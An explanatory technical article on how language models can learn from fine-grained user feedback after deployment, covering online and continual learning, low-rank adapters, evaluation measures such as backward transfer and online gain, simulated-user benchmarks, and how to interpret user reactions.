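# Architectures for learning from fine-grained human feedback during deployment

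## What it means for a model to learn while people use it

Most language models stop learning when their developers release them. Developers train them on text and human judgements beforehand, and later conversations with users don't change them. Learning from fine-grained human feedback during deployment aims to use those conversations to improve the model. Deployment is the period in which a model serves real users, after its main training has ended. Feedback is fine-grained when it comes often and concerns a small piece of behaviour, such as when a user accepts a suggestion, rewrites a phrase, or takes a robot's controls.

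*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. A user asks whether water is wet and wants a YES or NO answer. The model replies that yes, water is wet. The user writes back, "I said YES or NO only."

Suppose first that the model is frozen, in the sense that *Continual Learning in Neural Networks* (2019) describes: nobody changes its parameters after training and validation. The user's complaint joins the text that the model reads before its next answer, so that answer may well be a bare YES. But in a new chat the next morning, the same instruction can produce a full sentence again. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) points out that this kind of adjustment lasts only as long as the feedback stays in the dialogue. In a system that learns, the complaint still has an effect after the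 chat ends. Either some of the model's parameters have changed, or the system has saved a note about the complaint to consult later, and the model answers with a bare YES without another complaint.

It is less clear who should get the bare YES. This user surely should when asking for one word, and other users who give the same instruction probably should too. But if the model now answers "Is this mushroom safe to eat?" in one word without being asked to, it has generalized too far from one complaint.

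Kleine Buening and colleagues write a single interaction as a triple (x, y, o). The context x is the conversation so far, including the latest request; y is the model's response; and o is what the user does next. A conversation with several replies yields several triples, each with a longer x than the one before. The notation also fits other products. For a coding assistant, y can be a suggested line of code and o the programmer's edit. For a robot, y can be a movement and o the push that corrects it. Often there is no o. Of roughly 20,000 conversations in a public collection that Kleine Buening and colleagues used, about 6,000 ended after the first response. The other 14,000 yielded about 50,000 triples.

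A language model contains a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Given some text, the weights determine a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the model writes by choosing tokens according to those probabilities. Researchers call this mapping from context to probabilities the policy, π(y | x). To change the policy, they define a loss, a number that is high when the output is bad, and compute its gradient g, the rate at which the loss rises as each weight increases. A gradient step moves the weights w slightly in the opposite direction, to w − ηg, where the learning rate η sets the size of the move.

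The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another: KL(P‖Q) = Σ p log(p/q). Suppose that after the word YES, the old policy gave a comma probability 0.7 and stopping 0.3, while the updated policy gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The divergence of new from old is 0.1 ln(0.1/0.7) + 0.9 ln(0.9/0.3), or about 0.79. It would be zero if the update had changed nothing. Designers use KL divergence to penalise a model for drifting from its earlier version, and also to pull it towards a better set of probabilities.

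Three older fields supply most of the methods. Each rests on an assumption that live users break.

### Online learning

Online learning is the theory of learners that predict, receive feedback and update, one example or small batch at a time, with their score running all the while. Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, sets it up as a repeated game. On round t the learner commits to weights wₜ, pays a loss ℓₜ(wₜ), and receives some feedback on ℓₜ. Online gradient descent then takes one gradient step,

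wₜ₊₁ = Π(wₜ − ηₜgₜ),

where Π moves the weights back into the permitted region if the step has carried them outside it.

The rounds need not resemble one another. An opponent may even choose the losses to make the learner fail, so a raw total means little, and the theory compares the learner with a fixed choice u that had the whole sequence to itself:

Regret(u) = Σ ℓₜ(wₜ) − Σ ℓₜ(u).

If every loss is convex (bowl-shaped), no gradient is longer than L, and the permitted region is no wider than D, a suitable constant learning rate keeps regret after T rounds at or below DL√T. Average regret per round is then at most DL/√T, which is a tenth of DL after 100 rounds and a hundredth after 10,000. Small steps matter here, because always choosing whatever would have been best so far can fail badly. Orabona constructs alternating losses that make this rule jump between the two ends of its range and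 choose the wrong end on every round after the first, with regret of at least T − 3/2.

The loss of a deep network is not convex in its weights, so the guarantee does not carry over directly to a language model. A worse problem is where the loss comes from. *Less Regret via Online Conditioning* (2010) states the usual assumption, that the learner sees the whole loss function at the end of each round. The user who wanted YES or NO gave no score for the model's answer or for the answers it might have given instead. Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi's foreword to Orabona's book describes two more limited kinds of feedback. With bandit feedback, the learner finds out only whether its own prediction was right. With selective feedback, it finds out about only some of its predictions, like a spam filter whose users comment only on mail that reaches the inbox. Live reactions resemble both, and even "right" or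 "wrong" has to be inferred from the user's words. A deployed system therefore needs a judge, a rule or model that decides whether to learn from an interaction and what score to give it.

### Continual learning

van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024), in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, define continual learning as incremental learning from a stream of data whose distribution changes, where new knowledge should add to the old and not overwrite it. Neural networks do this poorly. A gradient step that lowers today's loss takes no account of last month's, although the same weights served both. In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues supposed that the many small changes might mostly cancel out as far as earlier tasks were concerned. Experiments by McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and by Ratcliff in 1990 showed drastic losses after even a little new training. This is forgetting,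 or in its severe form catastrophic forgetting. Lack of room does not explain it, since the same network learns both tasks when training interleaves them.

Freezing a model's weights prevents forgetting, but it also stops the model from learning. Milder limits on weight changes reduce learning to a lesser degree, a trade-off that van de Ven and colleagues call the stability–plasticity dilemma. Plasticity is a model's remaining ability to learn something new, and long training can reduce it. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports such a loss in models of 5 million to 314 million parameters (not counting the embedding tables), trained on a multilingual sequence and tested on Vietnamese text held out from it. Larger models kept their plasticity longer, but the delay grew more slowly than model size. These models are tiny by present standards, so applying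 the results to the systems people use is an extrapolation.

Many methods for reducing forgetting depend on knowing when one task ends and the next begins. *The Bayesian Approach to Continual Learning* (2025) finds this assumption in the vast majority of continual learning algorithms. *Task-Free Continual Learning* (2018) explains that a boundary is a good time to consolidate, for instance by refreshing the stored examples or saving a copy of the model. But a deployed model isn't told when a user switches from debugging to writing a wedding speech. For streams without boundaries, van de Ven and colleagues write each data point as a draw from a mixture, Σ πₖDₖ, where Dₖ is the data of task k and the proportions πₖ shift over time. A live service roughly fits this description, but it combines many users' mixtures, and the proportions are unknown. *Is Prompt Selection Necessary for Task-Free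 Online Continual Learning?* (2026) also treats the boundary-free setting as closer to real deployment, and as harder.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Continual Learning in Transition* that the classical field also assumed that learning happens in a training stage before deployment and that its results are stored in the weights. Neither assumption has to hold. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), continuously running agents adapt mostly by retrieving stored experience, without gradient steps.

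### Parameter-efficient updating

Where the weights do change, changing all of them for each user would mean storing a full copy of the model per user. Parameter-efficient methods train a small set of weights and leave the rest alone. In the commonest of them, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced under the name low-rank adaptation, a weight matrix W becomes

W + BA.

W stays fixed. If it has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where the rank r is small. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives 4,096 as a typical dimension and 8 as a typical rank. A square matrix with that dimension holds 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 numbers. B and A together hold 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536, about 0.4% as many.

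Training starts with B at zero, so the adapted model at first behaves exactly like the original. After training, an engineer can add BA to W, so that the adapted model runs as fast as the original, and can later subtract BA to recover the original. Hu and colleagues adapted two kinds of attention matrix in GPT-3 at rank 4, which cut the file for each adapted version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred versions then need about 354 gigabytes, including the shared model, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies.

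Hu and colleagues' LoRA setup learns from a fixed collection of contexts and targets, such as an article with its summary or a question with the database query that answers it. A user's reply like "I said YES or NO only" doesn't supply a target, so a person or a model has to work out what the response should have been. Longer replies are harder to interpret because one message can combine a correction, a preference and a new request, as Li and colleagues note. Users are also often polite about failure. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) describes people who thank the assistant for trying and move on, which a careless judge will read as praise. Wrong labels measurably harm learning. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight methods and found that online reinforcement learning, which was the best at absorbing changed facts, got worse when the reward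 was noisy.

Even a small adapter can have broad effects, because the term BA acts on every input that passes through the layer. Training it on one yes-or-no question can change answers on unrelated topics, such as mushrooms. Keeping the adapter separate makes a bad change easy to remove once someone has noticed it.

### How this differs from preference training before release

Nearly all widely used chat models have already learned from a different kind of human feedback. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between or rank two or more outputs for the same prompt. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each output a single score that predicts those choices, and developers then train the language model to produce outputs that score higher. The labels are explicit, and developers gather them before the training that uses them. Kongsilp contrasts this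 with learning on the job.

A live user sees one response and has no alternative to compare it with. Unlike annotators, who work from instructions, users have their own purposes and mention the model's faults only when that serves them. Some may try to push the model towards unsafe behaviour, and Kleine Buening and colleagues concede that their learning signal alone does not distinguish these users from honest ones. Each update also changes the responses that users react to, and those reactions supply the material for the next update. A mistake by the judge can therefore compound over successive updates, whereas a mislabelled comparison in a fixed dataset remains a single bad example.

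### Earlier attempts

The idea of correcting a model and watching it change is older than chatbots. In interactive machine learning, a person corrects a few examples, the system retrains, and the person reviews the result. In robotics, TAMER learns from a trainer's ongoing approval, while DAgger has an expert label the situations the learner reaches through its own behaviour. Work on dialogue systems more often reduced feedback to a number, but in 2016 Jason Weston studied question-answering models that improved by trying to predict what their teacher would say next.

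*Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019) extended that idea to open-ended chat. While talking, its "self-feeding" chatbot estimated from the conversation how satisfied its partner was, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the estimate was above 0.5, the partner's next message became an example to imitate. When it was below 0.5, the chatbot asked, "Oops! Sorry. What should I have said instead?", and the answer became an example for a second task, predicting the feedback. The researchers periodically retrained the model on everything collected.

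The bot was tested on picking the right reply out of 20. Trained on 20,000 ordinary examples, it was right 30.3% of the time; adding 60,000 corrections and 60,000 messages from satisfied partners raised this to 39.7%. With 131,000 ordinary examples, the same additions raised accuracy only from 44.7% to 46.3%. Adding 20,000 corrections helped about as much as adding 60,000 messages from satisfied partners. When Hancock and colleagues instead trained the bot on its own replies, keeping only those with high estimated satisfaction, accuracy fell from 30.3% to 22.7%. Collecting half of the corrections after an intermediate retraining, so that they addressed the newer model's mistakes, improved accuracy by 0.4 points, a small but statistically significant gain. Because the users were paid crowdworkers and the bot chose from ready-made replies, the experiment shows that a bot can learn from its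 conversations, but not what would happen over months of public use.

*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) used finer feedback. Annotators read long answers to questions and marked faulty spans by type: irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text; false or unverifiable facts; and missing information. A separate reward model learned to detect each type, with the first scoring parts of sentences, the second whole sentences and the third the whole answer. Training could therefore penalise a sentence containing a false fact without penalising the sentences around it. In a direct comparison with ordinary preference-based RLHF, annotators preferred the fine-grained model's answer in 30.5% of cases and the RLHF model's in 24.5%, and called the rest ties. The lead was modest, but the RLHF model had been trained on this same kind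 of overall preference. A separate experiment on toxic text gave a clearer result. Scoring every sentence lowered the toxicity measure to 0.081, compared with 0.130 when the whole text received one score.

The three rewards also conflicted with each other. Without the relevance reward, the average answer length grew from about 102 to 179 as the model copied more from its source passages.

All of this happened before any release. Wu and colleagues collected annotations once, on outputs from an early version of the model, and paid about $1.65 for each example, which took a worker about six minutes to annotate. Few users will spend six minutes annotating an answer without pay. More recent work tries to get comparable detail from what users already write. Kleine Buening and colleagues use a form of self-distillation in which the model recomputes the probability of each token in its answer, given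 the user's reply. The change in probability gives a score for that token.

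## Setting the requirements and the measures of success

To test whether a model "adapts to its users", we must first specify how fast it should adapt, in which situations, for whom, and what it must not lose. The user who wrote "I said YES or NO only" provides a test case for each of eight requirements.

| Requirement | What a tester would check |
|---|---|
| Learning from few examples | After one or two complaints, the model gives this user one word when asked for one word. |
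| Short delay | The change arrives when the product promises it, whether that means the next message or the next morning. |
| Effect confined to the right situations | A question about mushrooms, asked without the instruction, still gets a full answer. |
| Retention | The model still obeys the instruction several hundred lessons later. |
| Continued plasticity | The hundredth preference takes no more complaints to learn than the first. |
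| Separation between users | Another user's answers don't get shorter, and they contain nothing from the first user's chats. |
| Resistance to bad feedback | Mistaken or hostile complaints barely change the model's behaviour. |
| Ability to undo | After an engineer withdraws the lesson, the model behaves as if it had never learned it. |

### Requirements that conflict

A model that changes after a single complaint will sometimes change because of a mistaken one. Suppose that one complaint in ten is mistaken and that the mistakes are independent. Waiting for three complaints that agree reduces the chance that all three are mistaken to one in a thousand, but the user has to put up with the fault at least three times. Independence is also an optimistic assumption, because people who share a misconception will make the same wrong complaint. Collecting feedback before training adds further delay.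 Kongsilp's models worked through 30 tasks a day and trained at night, so a correction on the first task could not help with the other 29 that day.

A single complaint also rarely shows how widely it applies. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen et al., 2026) describes a simulated user who, during a personal conversation, asks an assistant to take one task at a time. This is saved in the assistant's memory file as a general rule, and the assistant then follows it at work, where the same user wants it to organise the topics instead. A system that generalises from few examples will make some errors of this kind, but if it never generalised, it would need a new complaint for every situation.

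Retention conflicts with plasticity even when the model has spare capacity, because people change their minds. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) changed its users' preferences partway through a test. One agent's only way to get feedback was to ask questions before acting. After the change it was systematically wrong but rarely asked anything, because its memory held a clear but outdated answer. Agents that received corrections after acting recovered much faster. A tester should therefore score retention against what the user wants now, and should not take a fall in clarifying questions as proof of success.

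Keeping users apart protects them from each other's mistakes but leaves less data to learn from. An experiment by Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, shows a similar trade-off between tasks. They trained networks to recognise handwritten digits in 20 tasks, each rotating the digits by a different angle. Separate networks for each task forgot nothing and averaged 56% accuracy after one pass through the data. One network trained on all the tasks shuffled together averaged 83%. Each separate network had a twentieth as many hidden units, so the lack of shared data explains only part of the gap.

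Undoing a lesson becomes harder as later lessons build on it. If lesson 12 shaped the answers that users reacted to in lessons 13 to 200, deleting lesson 12 leaves some of its influence behind. Restoring the checkpoint from before lesson 12 removes that influence, but it also removes the 188 later lessons. A service may have to accept that loss where the law requires it to delete someone's data.

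### Measuring learning and retention

For speed, a tester can count the interactions until the model has adapted. Let sₙ be the model's score on a fixed set of test prompts after n interactions with feedback. For a pass mark c and a run of k tests,

N = the smallest n for which sₙ, sₙ₊₁, …, sₙ₊ₖ₋₁ are all at least c.

Suppose the scores are 20, 60, 85, 55, 90, 95 and 90, the pass mark is 80, and k is 3. Then N is 5, because the score reached 85 after the third interaction but fell to 55 after the fourth. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato point out that testing after every example gives a full learning curve, from which a tester can read N. The tester has to measure the delay in hours separately. To test plasticity, the tester can compare N for early and late preferences of similar difficulty. If N keeps rising, the model is losing its ability to learn.

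The test prompts must be held out, meaning that the system never receives feedback on them. Otherwise it could pass by memorising answers. Held-out performance is the average score on these prompts. A tester needs one set of new situations where the lesson should apply and another of unrelated situations where nothing should change.

Held-out performance at the end can hide a bad experience along the way. Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience*, also measure online gain, the average difference between the learning agent and a frozen copy on the same stream of T tasks:

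J = (1/T) Σ E[uₜ(learning) − uₜ(frozen)],

where uₜ is the usefulness of the result on task t and E is the average over random variation in the agents' behaviour. In a stream of office tasks, EvoSkill, a method that turns feedback into reusable written skills, scored 6.5 points below the frozen agent while it was learning. On held-out tasks afterwards it scored 40.90, slightly above the frozen agent's 40.24. Anyone who looked only at the final test would have missed that users got worse service throughout the learning period.

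To compare tasks with different amounts of room for improvement, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, divide the gain by the most that the system could have gained:

normalised gain = (r_with − r_without) / (r_max − r_without).

Here r_with is the average reward when the system keeps its experience, r_without is the average when it starts each problem afresh, and r_max is the highest possible average. A system that goes from 0.40 to 0.55 on a task with a maximum of 1 has achieved 0.15/0.60, or 25%, of the available improvement. The best system that Asawa and colleagues tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in the input, reached 25.4%. They also measured the gain separately on the first problem after the environment changes (stability) and on the problems that follow (plasticity).

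Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's backward transfer measures how later learning affects earlier lessons. Let R(j, i) be the score on preference i after the model has learned preference j. With T preferences,

BWT = [1/(T − 1)] Σ [R(T, i) − R(i, i)], for i from 1 to T − 1.

Suppose three preferences score 80, 75 and 70 when the model learns them, and 60, 70 and 70 at the end. Backward transfer is the average change in score, leaving out the last preference because the model has had no time to forget it. Here it is [(60 − 80) + (70 − 75)]/2 = −12.5. This average hides the first preference's 20-point drop, which the user who gave it would notice. A frozen model would score zero, the same as a model that learned every preference and forgot none, so backward transfer is of little use without a measure of learning.

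Training longer on each new task can worsen backward transfer. When Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained an ordinary network on the rotated digits in sequence, a single pass through each task gave a final average accuracy of 53% and backward transfer of −8 points, while five passes gave 43% and −40 points. Results also depend on when the final test takes place. With Kongsilp's most careful judge, four of five models stayed near the best achievable performance for two weeks but had declined by day 60.

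Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, measure retention from one attempt to the next. Their hold rate is

P(pass at trial t + 1 | pass at trial t).

In one experiment, agents attempted 97 banking tasks with simulated customers, four times each, while a memory store carried lessons between trials. With Mistral Large, the hold rate was 0.88 when the agent learned only whether it had succeeded, and 0.65 when it also received the correct actions after each failure. Yet the agent with corrections solved 32 tasks at least once, while the agent without them solved only 16. A high hold rate can therefore mean that an agent has learned little and kept it. The hold rate also needs a baseline, since an agent without memory often repeats its successes. Claude Sonnet 5 with corrections had a hold rate of 0.83, compared with 0.70 for the same model without memory.

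The benchmark's usual reliability score, pass^4, would not have shown this learning. A task counts only if the agent passes all four trials, so an agent that fails once, learns the rule and then passes three times gets no credit. All the Mistral agents, including the one with no memory, scored 0.031. Tablan and colleagues also checked for side effects. Of the 13 tasks that Mistral solved at least once without memory, the two learning agents solved 11 and 10, losses small enough to be due to chance.

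Their feedback was always correct, which leaves resistance to bad feedback untested. Tan and colleagues tested it by withholding half of the feedback in one run and making it misleading with probability 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 in others. Even at 0.8, their method still scored higher than the frozen agent on held-out tasks. It writes a scoring checklist from both the feedback and the task itself, which limits the damage a misleading comment can do. The test covered only 20 training steps, so it can't rule out a slower decline.

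To test undo, an engineer can compare the restored model with a copy that never received the lesson. The KL divergence between their output probabilities on a broad set of prompts should be close to zero.

### How much feedback a measurement needs

Suppose that users accept 25% of a coding assistant's suggestions, and an update raises this to 26%. To detect the change, the developer shows suggestions from the old version in one arm of an experiment and from the new version in the other. By the usual convention, the developer accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists and wants an 80% chance, called the power, of detecting a real one. The number of shown suggestions per arm is then roughly

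n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

The constants 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. With p₁ = 0.25 and p₂ = 0.26, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.3799/0.0001, or about 30,000.

A service with millions of requests a day, such as the code editor Cursor, can quickly collect the required number of suggestions. If only a tenth of one million daily requests led to a shown suggestion, both arms would fill in less than a day. However, the formula applies to independent suggestions, and suggestions to the same person are not independent. If the developer assigns whole users to an arm, each user sees 30 suggestions, and the correlation between a user's reactions is 0.05, the requirement rises by a factor of 1 + 29 × 0.05 = 2.45, to about 73,000 per arm, which a large service can still collect easily.

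One person who gives 30 signals a day would need about 1,000 days per arm, or five and a half years for both. By then the person's work and preferences would have changed. Larger effects need far fewer signals, because the required number is inversely proportional to the square of the difference. Detecting a change from 25% to 35% takes about 325 suggestions, or 11 days, per arm, and a change from 25% to 50% takes about 55, or under two days.

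This suggests that small improvements in general quality belong in a shared model, where many users supply the evidence, while learning for one person should focus on preferences that are explicit or have large effects, such as the demand for one-word answers. A system can update on weaker signals from one person, but nobody will be able to tell whether those updates helped.

A system can also combine the two levels. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) first learns features of answers that matter to many raters, then fits a new user's preferences as a weighted combination of those features, so only the weights have to come from that user's examples. Accuracy still rose as the user supplied more examples, so sharing features reduces the need for data from each new user but does not remove it.

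### Benchmarks that simulate users

Experiments on real users are slow and expose people to faulty updates, so most researchers simulate them. *MemoryBench* (Ai, Tang and colleagues, 2025) combines 11 public datasets covering open-domain, legal and academic tasks in two languages. It splits the tasks four to one into training and test sets and generates feedback only on the training tasks. For tasks with a checkable answer, a program converts the score into a suitable comment or action. For open-ended tasks, a language model with an assigned persona writes a critique and estimates its satisfaction, and a program turns the estimate into a "like", a "dislike" or a click on "copy".

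Feedback can be tested in off-policy runs, where every system learns from the same record of conversations with the underlying model, or in on-policy runs, where each system receives feedback on its own answers and updates before the next batch. On-policy runs are closer to deployment, but some memory systems were so slow that a full run would have taken days or weeks. MemoryOS usually took more than 17 seconds to store the material for a single case. In the off-policy tests, none of the three specialised memory systems consistently beat plain retrieval, which searches the stored conversations and adds the relevant ones to the model's input. On tasks with short inputs and long outputs, the model with no memory beat them all.

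Ai and colleagues found that human annotators struggled to tell the simulated comments from human ones. But a comment can sound human and still be unusually helpful, especially when its writer has the grading criteria. In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li and colleagues checked whether feedback was relevant to the answer, identified a problem, and was specific and actionable. It met all these conditions in 97.0% of MemoryBench tasks but only 50.4% of tasks from WildFB, a collection of real conversations. Matching the two collections for type of task barely narrowed the gap, to 96.7% and 54.0%. A method that does well on MemoryBench has therefore had about twice as much usable feedback as it could expect from real users.

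MemoryBench tests whether feedback on some tasks improves answers to others. Li, Chen and colleagues built MemPABench to test whether an assistant learns how a particular person wants to be helped. Its four simulated users, based on anonymised television characters, each go through 99 sessions over four months. Each user has 14 kinds of preference, such as how much the assistant should explain or when it should ask before acting, with separate settings for work and personal life. Five of each user's settings change during that time. The users never state their settings outright and reveal them only through their reactions.

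One of its measures, context sensitivity, covers preferences that differ between work and personal life. The assistant gets credit only if it chooses correctly in both, so applying one setting everywhere scores zero. On another measure, the assistant gets credit for a changed preference only if it was right both before and after the change. Keeping notes in a file raised the score for following changes from 11.2% to 25.4%, but context sensitivity was 14.4%, compared with 21.8% for no memory. There were only 18 pairs of work and personal preferences, so that drop amounts to little more than one pair. Assistants that received the correct setting directly scored above 98% on both measures, so the difficulty lies mainly in learning the preferences from reactions and retrieving them later.

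Tan and colleagues' testbed, DEAL, simulates a user who delegates work. It has 3,800 tasks for learning and 400 for testing, in office work and AI research. The agent makes one attempt at each learning task, and a simulated user with a hidden checklist returns one score and one written comment. This is closer to ordinary use than repeated grading of the same task, though real users often give no feedback. Continual Learning Bench has no simulated users of this kind. Its feedback, such as database errors or failed forecasts, comes from the environment, so it can test whether a system learns from experience but not whether the system can interpret people.

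Some simulations provide much more feedback. *Preference-Driven Online Adaptation for Personalized Interaction Initiation in Proactive AI Assistants* (2026) uses a benchmark called ProPerSim to teach an assistant when to speak up. It simulates 32 users for 14 days, and every two and a half minutes each user tells the assistant whether it was right to speak or stay silent. That is about 359 verdicts per user per day, twelve times the 30 signals assumed in the calculation above. Speaking was appropriate at only 1.129% of these moments, so an assistant that always stayed silent would have been right almost 99% of the time.

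## Deciding which user reactions to learn from

Real users give far less feedback than the simulated users in ProPerSim, and much of the feedback they do give is ambiguous. Five kinds of reaction are common enough for a judge to consider.

| Reaction | What a judge can learn from it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting or rejecting the output | Whether the user kept it | People accept work that they haven't checked. |
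| Editing the output | Which part was wrong, and a better version of that part | The edited version may still be poor, or may suit only one person. |
| Marking spans of text | Where the fault is and, if the user gives a reason, what kind of fault it is | People mark different things and leave many faults unmarked. |
| Sending a follow-up message | Anything from "wrong" to a full correction | Courtesy and new requests can look like verdicts. |
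| Staying silent | Almost nothing by itself | Satisfied users and users who have given up both stop writing. |

### How often users react

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, looked for unprompted feedback in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chats with 25 language models. They read 300 conversations, kept the 223 that were in English and inoffensive, and found 101 pieces of feedback in 77 of those. In 37 of the 101, users repeated or rephrased their request; in 24, they asked for something that the answer should have included; in 18, they explained an error; in 13, they pointed out an error without explaining it; and in the other nine, they praised the model.

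Praise is even rarer in WildChat, which reflects everyday use more closely. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 10,000 follow-up messages, and the model labelled 82% neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) reports much more feedback, in over half of the messages late in a conversation. But most of its 109 conversations came from the set in which Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already found feedback, and conversations often run long because a problem is still unsolved.

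Programmers complain more often. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which open-source developers worked with coding agents. The developers objected to the agent's work in 45.7% of turns and interrupted it in another 4.5%. But the judge often has to infer from an objection what the developer wanted. *LiveAsset* (2026) examined 331 corrective or clarifying messages from the same collection and found that 135 pointed out a problem without stating any requirement.

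A user's silence is poor evidence of approval. In a sample of 100 conversations with Hancock and colleagues' self-feeding chatbot, annotators found 48 errors by the bot but only 11 pieces of feedback. A judge that treated silence as approval would have accepted most of those errors. Designers also can't count on users to give more praise. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) classified users' tone in 250,000 conversations as blunt in 81.5% of cases, meaning terse commands that don't acknowledge what the AI produced, and as polite in only 5.6%.

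### What a reaction reveals

It is easy to record whether developers accept an agent's code, but hard to interpret why they do. In Baumann and colleagues' sessions, 59.4% of the code that agents wrote ended up in the developers' commits. The share was 65.0% in sessions where the agent wrote virtually all the committed code, and 55.9% where the developer and agent shared the work. The higher share could mean that the code was better or that developers scrutinized it less. The agent-dominated sessions also introduced about 3.2 times as many security vulnerabilities per committed line as the shared ones, which suggests that better code is not the explanation.

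A system can learn from a user's edits in several ways. Suppose that an assistant drafts an email y and the user changes it to y′. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano et al., 2026) points out that the system can imitate y′, treat y′ as better than y, or count the changes and treat the total as a penalty. Imitation assumes that y′ is good. If the user corrected the greeting but left a clumsy second paragraph, the model will learn to imitate the clumsy paragraph too. The comparison assumes only that the user improved the draft. If the system counts changes, an unedited draft receives no penalty, as if the user fully approved of it. That is reasonable if the user sent the email, but not if the user closed the window and wrote a new one from scratch.

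Some products could observe behaviour that users don't intend as feedback. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded the mouse movements of 59 paid workers and tracked their gaze through webcams while they read answers to 1,336 questions. These data raised a reward model's accuracy from 55% to 64%. The gain is useful, although the starting accuracy was low and few users are likely to let a chatbot track their gaze.

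Researchers disagree about how much written follow-ups help. Liu and colleagues took answers that had drawn complaints, had a stronger model rewrite them either from scratch or with the complaint in view, and trained smaller models on the rewrites. With WildChat data, showing the complaint to the rewriter raised Vicuna-7B's score from 6.38 to 6.86 on a benchmark of short questions, but lowered it from 27.97 to 23.38 on a benchmark of longer, more detailed requests. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model trained to guess at unstated wishes may follow explicit instructions less closely.

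Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, blame the evaluation instead. They had models revise answers from real conversations, with and without the user's feedback. Feedback raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for a larger model and from 26% to 53% for a smaller one. For the cases where only the revision with feedback had fixed the problem, they asked another language model which revision was better. It chose the one that had fixed the problem in only 34% of the larger model's cases and 54% of the smaller one's. If automatic graders miss the fixes that feedback makes possible, their scores may not show that a training method has improved a model.

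Their own measure is also biased, because it is based on whether the revision addressed the feedback, which favours a revision written with the feedback in view. On the real conversations, human checks also agreed poorly with the automatic measure (Cohen's kappa was 0.24, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The evidence is firmer for answers that the researchers had deliberately corrupted, because they knew what the fault was. For those answers, kappa was 0.81, and feedback raised the smaller model's success from 42.7% to 77.9%. Feedback can clearly help a model repair the answer in question, but it is less clear that training on thousands of such repairs makes a better model.

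A repair can also suit one user but not others. If a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, that feedback is useful, but the next user may want meat. A screening model classified only 47.9% of the real feedback as applying to all users who ask the same question. Li and colleagues therefore sort the parts of each message by how widely they apply before training on them.

### When finer feedback helps

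Marking a span lets a user show where a fault is without writing the correction. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) compared this kind of feedback with ordinary A/B preferences between two answers. Annotators read pairs of long answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, marked passages they liked or disliked, ticked reasons on a checklist, and then picked the better answer. They marked an average of 4.7 disliked passages and 0.5 liked passages per answer. The same Llama model then rewrote each answer one disliked passage at a time, from left to right. Each rewrite produced a training pair in which the new version was preferred to the one before it.

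The extra marking took little time, probably because most of the work was reading. Annotators spent 455 seconds on a pair of answers under the full procedure and 419 seconds when they only had to pick the better one. The full procedure yields 10.4 training pairs on average, compared with one from picking the better answer.

Human evaluators compared the trained models' answers to 40 new prompts, and CH-Wang and colleagues converted the results into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. The model trained on stepwise repairs scored 1634, the model trained on A/B preferences 1465, and the original model 1383. The stepwise model's 169-point lead over the A/B model corresponds to winning about 73% of direct comparisons. The 95% confidence interval for that lead runs from 4 to 247 points, so the human evaluation supports a difference but leaves its size uncertain. An automatic evaluator,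 which made many more comparisons, estimated the lead at 253 points. The number of training pairs explains little of the lead, because a model trained on a random subset of the repairs, no larger than the other methods' datasets, still scored 1620.

The experiment doesn't show how much the human marks contributed. CH-Wang and colleagues did not test a model that found and repaired its own faults, so some of the gain may come from rewriting alone. The annotators also agreed moderately about which answer was better but hardly at all about which passages to mark. They had not been asked to mark every fault, so this need not mean that they disagreed, but a judge shouldn't treat an unmarked passage as approved. The annotators were also doing a job, and CH-Wang and colleagues leave for later work whether ordinary users would mark passages as a richer alternative to a thumbs-down.

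*Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (Collins, Kim et al., 2024) found that more detail can also make a reward model worse. The study, which was about image generators, used about 5,000 images that people had rated for overall satisfaction. One reward model learned to predict the overall rating directly. Others first predicted up to 12 attributes, such as whether the image was distorted, bright or funny and whether it matched the nouns in the prompt, and then combined these into a score with a linear formula. The direct model predicted ratings of new images better. When people compared images chosen by the direct model and the 12-attribute model, they preferred the direct model's choice 25.6% of the time and the 12-attribute model's 24.9% of the time, and were unsure about the rest.

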